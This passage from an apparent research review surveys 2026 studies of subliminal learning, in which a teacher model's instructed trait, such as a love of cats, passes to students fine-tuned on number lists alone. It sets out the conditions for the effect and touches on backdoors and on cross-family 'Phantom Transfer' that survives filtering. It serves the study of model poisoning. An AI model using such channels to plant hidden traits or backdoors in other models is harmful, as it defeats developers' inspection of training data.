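Poisoned text of that kind contains words that a careful reader could find. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student may name the teacher's animal much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

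The student's answers show that the lists carry some trace of the instruction to love cats, though nobody reading the lists would guess that the model that wrote them had been given it. A developer therefore can't rule out a learned regularity by inspecting the data. This result supports premise 2 more directly than Sun and colleagues' finding that students copy a teacher's writing style, because the pattern in the numbers changes answers to unrelated questions.

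*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also affects what the student says about animals. Traits that researchers could not induce by adding such a shift directly, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, did not pass to students either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cautions that its evidence on which signals carry a trait is mainly correlational.

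Later studies found that the effect occurs only under certain conditions:

- **Shared starting point:** the teacher and student normally have to come from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared.
- **Type of fine-tuning:** Nief and colleagues found the effect with low-rank adaptation but not when they trained all the weights. It was strongest when the number of added weights was neither very small nor very large, and the best number differed from one animal to another.
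- **Matching instructions:** a Qwen student whose teacher loved wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same background instructions as the fine-tuning, but in 12.9% with no instructions. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.
- **Model and trait:** Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and a preference for dolphins did not pass even between Qwen models.

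These limits make it unlikely that hidden traits explain the language-model results in the previous section. Schaffelder and Gatt's single-source test met two of the conditions, because it trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers using low-rank adaptation. But Nief and colleagues did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

The effect can reach beyond text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained 56 students from Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and pictures, on number lists alone. In 53 of them, the internal representation of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's trait. When a student replaced the part of an image generator that reads prompts, the generator drew the student's animal 4 to 9 percentage points more often, depending on the animal and the prompt. Colours and art styles did not carry over in this way.

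Students mostly picked up the topic, not the teacher's attitude to it. They named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers after learning from a teacher told to hate cats, and in 42% after learning from one told to love cats. The original model did so in 8%.

The amount of generated data also affects transfer. When Amjith and colleagues increased the number of lists from 10,000 to 100,000, the average shift in picture representations for animals and colours grew from 0.81% to 5.44% of the distance between other pictures and pictures of the trait. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found stronger transfer with more data from the teacher.

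These researchers deliberately gave their teachers the traits, and a preference for cats is not a vulnerability. The experiments therefore do not show that an ordinary generator's accidental habits make a student easier to attack. But Amjith and colleagues cite work in which backdoors passed between models in the same way, so a hidden pattern can transmit a weakness as well as a preference.

The original form of this channel would be unreliable for an attacker. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that it fails for many traits, models and training choices. However, the requirement for a shared base model may not protect developers from deliberate attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a favourable attitude in generated text and found that it passed between different model families, even after they had filtered or paraphrased the text.
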